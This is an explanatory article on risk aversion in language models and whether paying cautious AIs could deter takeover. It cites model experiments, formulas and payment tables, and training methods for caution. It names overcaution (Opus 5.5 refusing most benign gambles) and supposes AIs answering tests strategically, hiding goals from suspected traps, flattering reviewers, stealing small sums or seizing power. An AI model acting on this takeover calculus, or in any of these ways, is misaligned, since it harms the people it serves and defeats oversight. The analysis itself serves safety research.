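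Telling a model that its tokens would affect its own behaviour had a larger effect. In these versions, the prompts said that the more tokens a recipient got, the more strongly the researchers would steer its future answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by about one token, twice as much as for GPU cores. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also became more cautious. The prompts did not say how many cores or how much steering each token would bring, and the researchers did not try to convince the models that they would really provide either.

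When models distinguished between recipients, they were most cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 accepted about 22% less than the average when choosing for a person, compared with 4% less when choosing for itself. This may reflect an assumption that people dislike risk, or a view that it is wrong to gamble with someone else's property. A model's caution with a customer's money is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat its own.

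### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5 was the main exception to the drift among the leading models. In 13 more realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when managing a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the scenarios, and the largest shifts came when its own autonomy, number of users, energy supply or computing power was at stake. In the computing power scenario, it had to choose between a routine that kept its processing speed steady and one that would either raise it to 200 teraflops or cut it to 30.

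In the autonomy scenario, the gamble gave the model an even chance of making 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review. The average was 45, but Opus 5 accepted guaranteed amounts far below that, including 14. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

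This explanation raises a problem for the method, because a certainty equivalent measures risk attitude only if the model wants more of whatever is on offer. A model that sees no benefit in extra autonomy may turn down the gamble without being averse to risk. The pension scenario has a milder version of this problem. Opus 5 pointed out that a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them, which is a reason for caution based on how the money affects teachers.

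Opus 5 also answered less consistently than the other models. When the researchers repeated the token game, Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Swapping the order of the options changed its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed it by 1.46. Neither change affected the other three models. The paper's figures contradict its text, which describes Opus 5 as more stable than the others.

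Caution was generally steadier when the bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Rewording these prompts moved the switching point by at most 6% of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes, compared with 15 to 24% when the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity. A clear threshold may give a model a simple rule to follow, just as calculating averages does.

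Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5.5 as even more risk-averse, but they could not measure its certainty equivalents because it refused so many questions. It refused every time it was playing for its own tokens, even though the tokens had no use. It refused 69% of the time when playing for a person, and up to a third of the time when the prompt contained only a gamble. Opus 5 had answered all 17,750 prompts it was given.

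Some of these refusals depended on the prompt's wording, which a dislike of risk would not explain. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% of the time when it described the sure option first. The researchers attribute the refusals to a safety filter that gave no reason for them. If they are right, the refusals don't show which option the model would have chosen.

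### Consistency between tasks

If a model has one risk attitude, it should be relatively cautious or relatively bold in every task. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested this in six models and 100 people. The three tasks were steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and choosing investments. Participants first rated how dangerous the situation was, then picked one of five actions ranging from cautious to bold. Comparing the actions of models that gave the same danger rating distinguishes accepting a risk from failing to notice it.

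Most of the models behaved consistently within each task. At a given level of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its most common action almost every time, while the least consistent model, Grok 4, did so about 80% of the time. The models also varied less in their risk attitudes than the people did.

The evidence for consistency between tasks is more mixed. Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the order for the drone had a correlation of only 0.33 with the order for each of the other tasks, which is not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues treat Grok 4 as a single exception, but it makes up a sixth of this small sample.

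The tasks may also measure things other than risk attitude. The patient task used a standard hospital scale of urgency, so a model's choices may partly reflect its knowledge of the rules for applying that scale. The investment task could likewise measure knowledge of ordinary financial advice.

The form of the question can also change a model's apparent attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were less cautious when the same gamble paid out in tokens instead of dollars. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly risk-neutral in an experiment with stakes of up to $10 million, where none of the gambles carried a chance of getting nothing. In another experiment, it valued a coin toss for $400 or nothing at only about $123. In its explanations, the model often wrote that the decision-maker's attitude to risk was unspecified and chose a default, which changed with the stakes.

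### From answers to actions

Even a consistent answer may not predict what a model would do. Economists do not fully trust people's hypothetical answers either, because people are usually more cautious with real money. Mikaelson and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues (2025) and Slama and colleagues (2026) as evidence that language models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their actions. Needham and colleagues (2025) also report that models can often detect that they are being tested.

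A misaligned AI would have another reason to answer differently from how it would act. If it expected developers to restrict models that seemed bold, it could choose the sure amount over the gamble in every question and still gamble when given a real opportunity. Similarly, an AI that wanted to seem content with its present role could claim to be impatient. Most current models probably don't answer strategically, but a test that relies on their answers could not detect it if they did.

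The choices in these tests also differ from the ones that matter most for a power grab. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, whereas an attempt to seize power might have a 1% chance of success and an enormous prize. People often overweight small probabilities, and a model that has learned this from them could be reckless at long odds even if it looks risk-neutral at even odds. The longest delay that Fish and colleagues tested was five years, so their results do not show whether any model cares about the next century.

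These answers are better evidence about decisions that people delegate. If a customer asks a model to choose between two savings plans without further instructions, the model is in much the same position as in the test. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to compare models, and say it is still unclear whether a model's implied interest rate would be the same in other settings. Mikaelson and colleagues plan to test whether their risk profiles predict risky behaviour by AI agents, such as cheating on a task to earn a higher reward or breaking safety rules.

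## Would risk aversion keep an AI from trying to seize power?

A power grab is a gamble, so an AI that dislikes gambles has a reason to avoid trying it. That reason disappears if the AI has nothing to lose. A very cautious AI that expected its developer to delete it tomorrow would take a 1% chance of escaping today, because failure would leave it no worse off. An AI's caution protects people only if it expects to get something it wants by cooperating with them.

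Shulman (2010) made an early version of this argument in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Omohundro had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and gain resources, which could bring them into conflict with people. Shulman replied that this is less of a threat when an AI might lose the conflict, because a lower chance of winning makes the AI less inclined to try as well as less likely to succeed. The AI's choice depends on how its expected utility from cooperating compares with its expected utility from conflict, counting both victory and defeat. If developers cannot make AIs robustly safe, Shulman suggests, they could still build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

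Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, breaks this comparison down further. The AI must be able to plan a takeover and carry the plan out. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and be of use. Finally, its incentives must favour the attempt over its best alternative. If the AI weighs outcomes by their probabilities, a simple version of this last condition is

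p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the AI's chance of success, A is the value it places on having taken over, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over. F is the value of a failed attempt, and S is the value of the best alternative. Carlsmith points out that A depends on the kind of takeover available. An AI might want to rule a flourishing country but see little value in ruling one it had to destroy to conquer.

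In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose she rates her ordinary life at 60, prison at 10, and life as a rich fugitive under a new identity at 90, minus 15 for having to lie and steal. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 10 = 42.5, which is less than 60, so she doesn't try it. She would need a chance of success above about 77% to prefer stealing. If success were certain, her fear of prison would no longer deter her.

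Risk aversion over resources mainly affects the gap between A and S. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) may get barely more utility from a galaxy than from a few thousand dollars, so a modest payment could close most of that gap.

### The price of cooperation

Forethought calculates how large the payment would have to be. Its example is a misaligned AI that wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it cooperates, its developer will pay it and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes. If it tries to take over and fails, it gets nothing.

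A risk-neutral AI would value a 50% chance of seizing the universe as highly as a guaranteed half of it, so the developer would have to offer more than half, even if the AI were certain that the developer would keep its promise. If the AI thought there was only a 51% chance of that, the offer would have to exceed 98%. The developer would be left with almost nothing, and an AI that received so much might soon be able to seize the rest. The AI would also have little reason to believe such an offer.

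The result is very different for an AI with the CARA utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). Its utility is 0 after a failed attempt and almost 1 after a successful one, so an attempt with a chance p of success is worth p. If q is the chance that the developer really pays, an offer of x is worth q × (1 − e^(−αx)). The AI cooperates if

q × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p

Dividing by q and rearranging gives e^(−αx) < 1 − p/q. Taking logarithms then gives the payment that the developer must exceed:

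x = −(1/α) × ln(1 − p/q)

When α is 0.01, p is 50% and q is 51%, this is just over $393, which Forethought rounds up to $394. The table shows the results for other probabilities with the same α.

| AI's chance of taking over | 51% chance of payment | 90% chance of payment | 99% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| 10% | $22 | $12 | $11 |
| 50% | $393 | $81 | $70 |
| 80% | no payment is enough | $220 | $165 |
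| 95% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough | $321 |

The required offer stays small unless p is close to q. It grows without limit as p approaches q, and once p reaches q no offer is enough, because even the whole universe is worth no more than q to the AI.

A developer could spread these totals over time as wages. For an AI that discounts at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. Forethought estimates that this wage is roughly 0.1% of what companies charge for the output of their best models. It recommends paying tens to thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may have a moral claim to fair pay. It also recommends paying every instance separately, in case instances do not care about money that goes to other copies.

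In response to the worry that payments would help an AI rebel, Forethought compares them to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup, but it may make them much less willing to try.

The AI need not be as cautious as the one in the example. With α at one millionth, the price at p = 50% and q = 51% is about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be much less than the value of a day of superintelligent work. But both versions of the AI are far more cautious about very large sums than the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested.

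Other kinds of risk aversion would make cooperation more expensive. An AI with constant relative risk aversion (γ = 2) would need a payment equal to its existing wealth if it were certain of being paid, had a 50% chance of taking over, and would keep its savings if it failed. It would need $1,000 if it had $1,000, and $1 million if it had $1 million. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (α = 0.01) would need about $69 in both cases.

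A weak linear goal could defeat the scheme. Suppose an AI has the CARA utility function from the earlier example, with a small linear term, w/1,000,000, added to it, and values controlling the world at $1 quadrillion. The linear term makes an even chance of control worth 500 million units of utility, while the CARA part never exceeds 1. The developer would have to offer the AI about half a quadrillion dollars, even though it looks extremely cautious in bets of a few hundred dollars.

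### When success is nearly certain

No developer can guarantee payment, so an AI that was confident enough of success would attempt a takeover however much it was offered not to. If it thought it had a 99% chance of being paid, it would attempt a takeover once it put its chance of success at 99%. Making the AI more risk-averse, by changing α, would affect the size of the payment needed but not this threshold.

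According to Carlsmith, much of the classic literature on AI risk assumes an AI that can take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do. So it will attempt a takeover if it sees even a slight benefit in having more power.

Forethought accepts that payments would not restrain an AI this powerful, and hopes to make deals first with weaker AIs, including earlier versions of the same model that are still in training. These AIs would have good reasons to doubt their chances of seizing power, because an apparent opportunity might be a test or monitors might be watching. Developers could pay them to reveal any misaligned goals, find security flaws, watch other AIs and help with research on aligning their successors.

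The weaker AIs could still be powerful. An AI that gave itself an 80% chance of taking over would still accept $220 if it thought it had a 90% chance of being paid. But the plan requires a long enough period in which AIs can do useful safety work and are still unsure they could take over. If an AI's chance of success jumped from 30% to 99.9% within a month, developers would have little time to use its help.

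An AI that was certain to win might still have reasons to leave people something. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. The model includes the idea of an all-encompassing interest, a stake in the output of the whole economy, which gives a ruler reason to leave people enough to stay productive. This restraint doesn't depend on risk aversion, but it limits how much an AI takes rather than whether it seizes control, since a ruler can tax moderately and still refuse to give up power.

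### Promises the AI does not believe

An AI has several reasons to doubt an offer of payment. Its developer controls almost everything it sees, so a real offer may look exactly like a test. Developers and users are also likely to make fake offers, which reduce trust in the real ones. If the payment is years away, the AI may expect society to change too much for the promise to hold. The balance of power may also shift, giving whichever side gained less reason to keep its word.

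Forethought thinks the most important remedy is to actually pay AIs, both in training and in ordinary use. Companies could also set aside a channel in which they never make fake offers, or give a charitable trust a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Governments could go further and let AIs own property and enforce contracts. Small payments help because a capable AI would know the developer could easily afford them, and it could look at a long record of similar payments.

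That record would have to show that AIs could spend their wages on what they wanted, as well as receive them. An AI that wants paperclips benefits only if it can buy paperclips, and the developer might block the purchase. Suppose the AI sees a 95% chance that the money will arrive and a 60% chance that the developer will then approve the purchase. The q in the formula is then only 57%. Strict vetting makes payments safer but less effective, because it lowers q.

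Outsiders could try to outbid the developer, but a cautious AI would mostly ignore the size of their offers. If it saw a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer and a 50% chance of getting the whole universe from a stranger, it would choose the developer's offer. The developer can usually be more credible, because it has a public record and a stranger's offer might be a test. But if an AI trusted an outsider more than its developer, the outsider could win it over with a few hundred dollars.

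Threats may be harder to deal with than bribes. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so an outsider could gain great influence over the AI by threatening something it hated. The developer can withhold wages from an AI that gives in, and can usually see the AI's behaviour better than an outsider can. The developer could also promise extra pay to AIs that report threats. These measures might not be enough if the threatened harm were much worse than losing the wages.

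### When cooperating is also risky

Even an honest developer may retire an AI that cooperates, delete it or retrain it to have different goals. If the AI cares about being there to spend the money, these risks reduce q.

This is a particular problem for delayed payments, which Forethought suggests for work whose quality people cannot yet judge. An AI that discounts at 10% a year would want about $633 in five years in place of $394 now. If the 10% reflects impatience, a developer can make up for it by offering more money. But suppose the AI does not mind waiting, has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, and values only what it can spend itself. Its chance of still being in service after five years is about 3%. If it has a better chance than that of taking over now, no delayed payment, however large, can persuade it to wait.

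Regular wages reduce the problem. If an AI faces a steady hazard rate h and earns c a year until its replacement, the term e^(−αx) in the calculation becomes

h / (h + αc)

Suppose that a successful takeover would remove the hazard of replacement, and let p be 50%, q 51% and α 0.01. An AI with a 50% yearly chance of replacement would need about $9.50 a day, because a high wage protects it against an early end. An AI certain to last but with an equally steep pure time preference, 69% a year, would need only about 75 cents a day. Raising the chance of payment to 90% would cut the short-lived AI's wage to about 24 cents a day, so its trust that it will be paid matters more than exactly how long it serves.

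The wages would also have to continue to deter the AI from rebelling, since it cannot lose money it has already spent. If a developer instead made a one-off payment to an AI for revealing a misaligned goal, the developer would probably then want to retrain it. The AI would have to spend the money before being retrained, or trust someone else to spend it on that goal later. Relying on someone else could work well for an AI that only wants paperclips to exist, but badly for one that wants to make them itself.

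### Preventing catastrophes and reducing uncertainty

A cautious AI might also seize power because it thinks that leaving people in charge is dangerous. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) gives enormous weight to very bad outcomes. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Each dollar lets it make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. With a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.01, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

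Suppose that there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and that a successful takeover would prevent this. An attempt with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperation leaves it at 20%, so the AI seems to have a strong reason to rebel. Forethought replies that a cooperating AI has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can spend on blue paperclips whether or not the red ones appear:

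| Choice | Red paperclips with no payment to offset them | Red paperclips with 394 blue ones to offset them |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a takeover | 10% | 0% |
| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% |

This AI considers 2,000 red paperclips alone about 50 times as bad as 2,000 red paperclips with 394 blue ones, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate. Its strong aversion to the worst outcome also leads it to value even a small improvement to that outcome.

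The reply fails if money would not help in the catastrophe the AI fears. Suppose the danger is another AI that would destroy the first AI's paperclips and confiscate its savings. Then q must be the chance that the developer pays and the payment makes the result less bad. With a 50% chance of taking over and a 90% chance of payment, the AI cooperates only if it thinks the payment has more than a 56% chance of helping. In a war that one side wins completely, a few hundred dollars might make no difference.

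Uncertainty about the distant future might also motivate a cautious AI to seize power. Even if the developer pays reliably, the number of paperclips in the world will still depend on what billions of people do. A small purchase could change who meets whom and which children are born, with large and unpredictable effects. An AI that controlled the world could remove much of this uncertainty.

Forethought shows that this motive adds very little to the payment an AI would need in order to cooperate. In its example, a successful takeover produces only 1,000 extra paperclips, and the AI needs enough money to make 392.95 paperclips if it ignores the uncertainty. However uncertain the future is, that figure rises to at most 393.18. Uncertainty makes a failed attempt and cooperation worse by the same factor, so its only effect is to make success look better by comparison. This barely raises the payment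 because the formula already assumes that success is as good as it could be. The argument holds only if the background uncertainty is the same after a failed attempt as after cooperation, and does not depend on whether the developer pays.

### Sensible goals and risky work

The caution that makes an AI willing to accept a small payment could also make it bad at important decisions. Suppose an AI cares only about saving lives, can save one for each dollar it has, and has an α of 0.01. It would rather save 500 people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving a billion.

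Forethought acknowledges that an AI devoted only to human welfare could behave terribly if it were this cautious. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if following it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

Payments would make such an AI somewhat more tolerant of risk. If it had a 90% chance of being able to use its payment in a catastrophe, it would have no relief in only a tenth of possible catastrophes, so it could accept an instruction that made catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. But if the original risk was very low, useful work might increase it a thousandfold, and the AI would accept that work only if its chance of being able to use the payment exceeded 99.9%.

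For this reason, Forethought advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. It thinks caution suits AIs that follow instructions within fixed limits better, and these are closer to what companies are already trying to build. For such an AI, the worst outcome would be a serious act of disobedience, so caution should make it more obedient.

Some critics make the more practical objection that an AI that avoided all risk would be of little use for research or negotiation, because both involve taking chances. The usual answer is that the AI would be cautious with its own money but not with its employer's. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and a developer could do the same. For example, it could pay an AI with an α of 0.01 nothing if a project made no profit, $60 for a profit of $5 million, and $230 for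 a profit of $10 million. The AI would then be about indifferent between a sure profit of $5 million and a coin toss for $10 million or nothing, as a risk-neutral company would be.

Such a contract is harder to write when nobody can tell good work from bad. An AI that is paid only when people accept its research might tell them what they want to hear. A developer could instead pay a steady wage for following instructions without suspicious behaviour, plus a bonus years later if the research turns out to be good. The wage would discourage rebellion, and the bonus would give the AI a reason to do honest work.

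The bonus may be a weak incentive for a very cautious AI. An AI with α = 0.01 that is certain of $800 in wages has 99.97% of its maximum utility, so no bonus could persuade it to take a 1 in 2,000 risk of losing those wages. If honest research involved telling the developer something unwelcome, and the AI thought it might lose its job for doing so, it would probably keep quiet.

### Petty theft

Too much caution could also make small crimes more attractive. Forethought compares a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. The AI with α at 0.01 cooperates, but one with α above about 0.07 would steal, because it cares more about getting something than about how much it gets. Forethought treats this as the main reason not to make AIs as risk-averse as possible.

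At the recommended level of caution, the problem remains for slightly larger thefts. By the same calculation, the AI with α at 0.01 would steal any sum above about $70 if the theft had a 99% chance of success. If it saw a 90% chance of being paid, the threshold would rise to about $222. A developer could remove the temptation by making payment more certain than a successful theft. If the AI saw a 99.9% chance of receiving $1,000, it would turn down any theft with a 99% chance of success, however large. The developer would therefore need both a reputation for paying and good security around small sums, because petty theft is likely to be much easier than taking over the world.

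### Fewer failed attempts

Some critics would prefer misaligned AIs to take risks. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover with only a small chance of success, and people who caught it would learn it was dangerous while they could still respond. A cautious AI might accept payments or do nothing until its chances were much better. A failed attempt would also be more dramatic than a confession in a laboratory, so it might do more to persuade governments to act.

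However, relying on failed attempts means accepting that some might succeed. If ten AIs each made an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one took over would be 18%. The attempts that came closest to succeeding would probably be the most persuasive. Even then, a company might dismiss the attempt as a malfunction or keep it secret, and the AI might have prepared an innocent explanation.

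Cautious AIs could provide evidence of misalignment more safely than through an attempted takeover. A developer could give an AI money to donate to a particular charity and promise not to punish it for spending the money on something else. A misaligned AI that believed the promise would have a reason to disobey and so reveal what it wanted. Many people could repeat this experiment themselves, which they could not do with an attempted takeover.

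An AI might be too cautious to accept even this offer. If it suspected the experiment was a trap, its safest choice would be to donate the money as instructed and keep hiding its goals. Companies might make the problem worse by retraining any model that took the money until it stopped doing so. Retraining could remove the misaligned goal, but it could also teach the model to refuse deals, and the developer would then get no warning from either a failed attempt or a confession.

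## Can caution be trained so that it holds at high stakes?

The choice that matters most for safety is whether an AI gambles for control of the world, but developers cannot safely train it on real chances to take over. They have to train it on small gambles over money and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones.

An AI's choices between small gambles may reveal very little about whether it would be cautious at high stakes. The agent described earlier, whose utility function adds a weak linear term to constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), is almost exactly as cautious as a pure CARA agent about small gambles, but nearly risk-neutral about enormous ones. Training on gambles below $1,000 would hardly favour one agent over the other, although only the pure CARA agent would accept a small wage in place of a chance to rule the world.

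### From $100 to astronomical sums

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far caution generalises in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on written gambles with prizes of up to $100, using the choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA, α = 0.01) as the standard. They then tested it on prizes up to 10^98 times as large. In these questions, a "cooperate" option gave better odds of a moderate payoff, and a "rebel" option gave worse odds of a vast one. The prompts told the model to treat the sums as representing huge quantities of resources, because models otherwise objected that such amounts dwarf the world economy.

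| Training method | What it does | Share of astronomical gambles in which the model cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked examples of cautious answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some examples two or more options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to prefer a cautious answer to a risk-neutral one | 52% |
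| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers for use in reinforcement learning. Given two pieces of reasoning, it ranked the suitably cautious one above a risk-neutral or overcautious one 99.6% of the time. Judging an answer is easier than producing one, but the result suggests that developers could automate the scoring.

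Cooperating in 70% of cases is far from a reliable safeguard. A model that cooperated at that rate would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating on all of ten independent occasions. To keep the risk of even one rebellion below 1% across a thousand opportunities, it would have to cooperate about 99.999% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe this level of consistency as an open problem.

For a model that calculates, the test is also easier than the 98 orders of magnitude suggest. With α at 0.01, a prize of $2,000 already brings a CARA agent within about two billionths of its maximum utility, so a prize of 10^77 dollars has almost exactly the same utility. A model that had learned the formula could apply it to any sum without having any view about what it would do with a galaxy. The experiment shows that a way of answering can carry over to much larger numbers, which is weaker evidence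 of how a model would choose if the prize were real.

### Describing a cautious character

Training on gambles might teach a model only how to answer questions about gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote short descriptions of a cautious character, called constitutions, and trained models to follow them. One trait reads "I am risk-averse, not timid" and describes the character as accepting small risks when they are clearly worthwhile. Other traits specify a CARA utility function with α = 0.01 and require the model to write out its calculations.

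The researchers trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had a constitution in its prompt. The model answered open-ended questions without the constitution, and training moved its word choices towards those the copy would have made. It thus learned to act as though the constitution were always present. The 960 questions covered subjects such as personal finance, charitable grants and the allocation of computing power. None used the format of the main test, which was a choice between two options with numerical odds.

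The researchers used two Qwen and two Gemma models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All four readily followed a constitution when it was in the prompt, but the Gemma models learned it much better from training. The amount of training text mattered more than most details of the constitution. Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. Gemma models changed little over roughly the first two million tokens (word fragments) and then improved sharply, so a developer who stopped a trial early might wrongly conclude that the method did not work.

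Statements about what the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", produced more cautious choices in all four models than instructions about what to do in particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

On the standard questions about money, character training performed about as well as training on the gambles themselves. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", placing the decision inside a longer task, or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On these variations, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for the models trained directly on gambles. When asked to allocate a budget freely instead of choosing from a list of options, the gamble-trained models often repeated the format they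 had learned and staked the whole budget.

The advantage did not extend to Gemma, where the gamble-trained models did as well or better. The comparison also favours character training somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of twelve constitutions for each model after seeing the results. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote Forethought's proposal, worked on both sets of experiments, so replication by other groups would be valuable.

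Some models learned to be cautious without learning how cautious to be. On gambles close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was overcautious every time. This could matter because an AI that is too cautious may prefer a nearly certain small theft to a less certain wage.

Training for caution also made all four models more inclined to choose smaller, immediate rewards over larger, later ones. The models may have learned to associate a cautious character with taking what is available now. Greater impatience might make a slow plan for gaining power less attractive, but it would also make delayed payments less effective. An AI that discounted at 50% a year would want about $3,000 in five years to give up $394 today, while one that discounted at 10% would want about $633.

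Other changes were smaller or less consistent. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, and measures of power-seeking changed modestly. The models' stated interest in wealth also changed little, even though the constitutions described a character with no desire for vast resources. Training may have changed how the models handled gambles more than it changed their goals.

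### Caution at work and caution over one's own resources

Under their constitutions, the models were to be cautious only with their own resources and to follow a user's wishes when handling the user's money. Dhoot and colleagues found that caution carried over strongly to gambles over GPU hours in the Gemma models, but more weakly to gambles over a user's money. The second result counts as weaker generalisation in their test, but it may partly reflect models following their constitutions correctly.

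Other kinds of safety training also encourage caution, but mostly about the effects of a model's work. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for models that are "broadly safe", meaning they do not undermine appropriate human oversight. A developer could also tell a model to accept a worse average outcome in its work to reduce variance. Such a model might back up a customer's database before every change, even if the backups took more time on average than they saved.

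This kind of rule does not make the model's second billion dollars worth less to it than its first. A model that sincerely followed the rule in everything it did would also avoid attempting a takeover, since few actions have more variable results. But a misaligned AI might follow the rule only when it expected someone to check. If it were risk-averse about its own resources, it would have a reason to accept payment rather than attempt a takeover, even if it did not care about the rule.

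Ordinary safety training may still have some effect on risk attitude. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) compared 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless made them more risk-averse in economic tasks. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a fall of 2 to 8% in its appetite for risk. The researchers present this partly as a drawback, because it can discourage worthwhile investments. However, an AI that recommends safe investments to clients could still be willing to take large risks on its own behalf.

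Engineers also use the term "risk-averse" for training that reduces rare but very harmful outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that improves a model's worst results instead of its average result, and proposes a version with an adjustable level of caution. Such training could make a chatbot less likely to give a dangerous answer, but it does not deal with the chatbot's attitude to money or computing power.

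### Gambles that pay out

Capable AIs may learn to recognise hypothetical gambles and treat them as exercises. Forethought therefore proposes two training methods that use real payments. In Resource Lottery Training, an AI chooses between options such as a sure $4 and a coin toss for $10 or nothing. Training reinforces the choice a CARA agent would make. The developer then runs the lottery and lets the AI decide how to spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

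The right choice depends on the size of the sums. An agent with α = 0.01 values the $10 toss at $4.88, so it should turn down the sure $4. If every sum were ten times larger, it should take the sure $40, because it values the $100 toss at only $38.

This means that a developer can use affordable lotteries to teach only extreme caution. An agent with an α of one millionth is still cautious enough for some deals, but a developer would need gambles of around $1 million to distinguish it clearly from a risk-neutral agent.

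Forethought identifies two other weaknesses. The lotteries would occupy only a small part of training, and the rest might teach the AI a different attitude to risk. The developer also needs to know what odds the AI assigns to each outcome. The AI might therefore learn to be cautious in gambles with known odds, such as roulette, but not when it has to judge its own chances of a successful rebellion.

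The second method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, is meant to avoid both problems. The developer leaves the AI's ordinary tasks and rewards unchanged but pays the AI according to the reward it earns. The payments are such that each unit of reward adds the same amount to the utility of a CARA agent. Without discounting, the payment for a reward of r is

P = −(1/α) × ln(1 − βr × e^(αA))

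Here A is the wealth the AI already has and β sets the scale of the payments. The expression inside the logarithm must stay above zero, so the developer has to cap rewards and wealth and choose a small enough β. Take an AI that starts with nothing and receives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a task, with α at 0.01 and β at 0.9:

| Reward | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $25 |
| 0.5 | $60 |
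| 0.75 | $112 |
| 1 | $230 |

Suppose the AI can do the task in a safe way that always earns a reward of 0.55, or a bold way with an even chance of earning 1 or 0. The safe way pays about $68 and the bold way pays $115 on average. An AI that was risk-neutral over money would choose the bold way. But its average reward would then be 0.5 instead of 0.55, so training would push it towards the safe way, whether or not the developer knew what odds the AI had in mind.

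The method has no effect on attitudes to risk if a task can only succeed or fail. With just two possible payments, every AI that wants money will try to maximise its chance of the larger one. Forethought suggests using tasks with graded results, or letting AIs bet on their own success.

A more basic limitation is that an AI can earn just as much reward by ignoring the money and caring only about finishing its tasks, or only about reward. Training discourages risk-neutral attitudes to the payments, but it would teach such an AI nothing about money. If the AI later came to value resources for some other purpose, its attitude to risking them might be quite different.

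Rewarding an AI with points that the developer controls would be cheaper than paying it money, but the AI could be cautious about points and still want as many paperclips as possible. Forethought conjectures that training with real resources would change the AI's final goals as well. An AI that was risk-neutral over both paperclips and dollars would have to change its goal, acquire false beliefs about what money can buy, or become irrational in order to become cautious. Forethought expects the goal to change, because false beliefs and irrationality would hurt the AI's performance elsewhere. But the AI might instead keep its goal and learn a separate habit for small gambles.

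### Why caution might be easier to train than good goals

A developer can use a formula to calculate the right choice in a gamble, which is much easier than judging whether an AI that has written millions of lines of code has followed its instructions. With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the developer doesn't need to know how rich the AI considers itself or whether it counts other instances' money as its own, because neither affects the right choice.

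Caution is also a broad target. An AI that wants paperclips, which would be a failure if training were meant to make it follow instructions, is a partial success at caution if it is risk-averse over resources. Its preferences don't have to match an exact formula, as long as it prefers the payments people will actually offer to the opportunities for rebellion that will actually arise.

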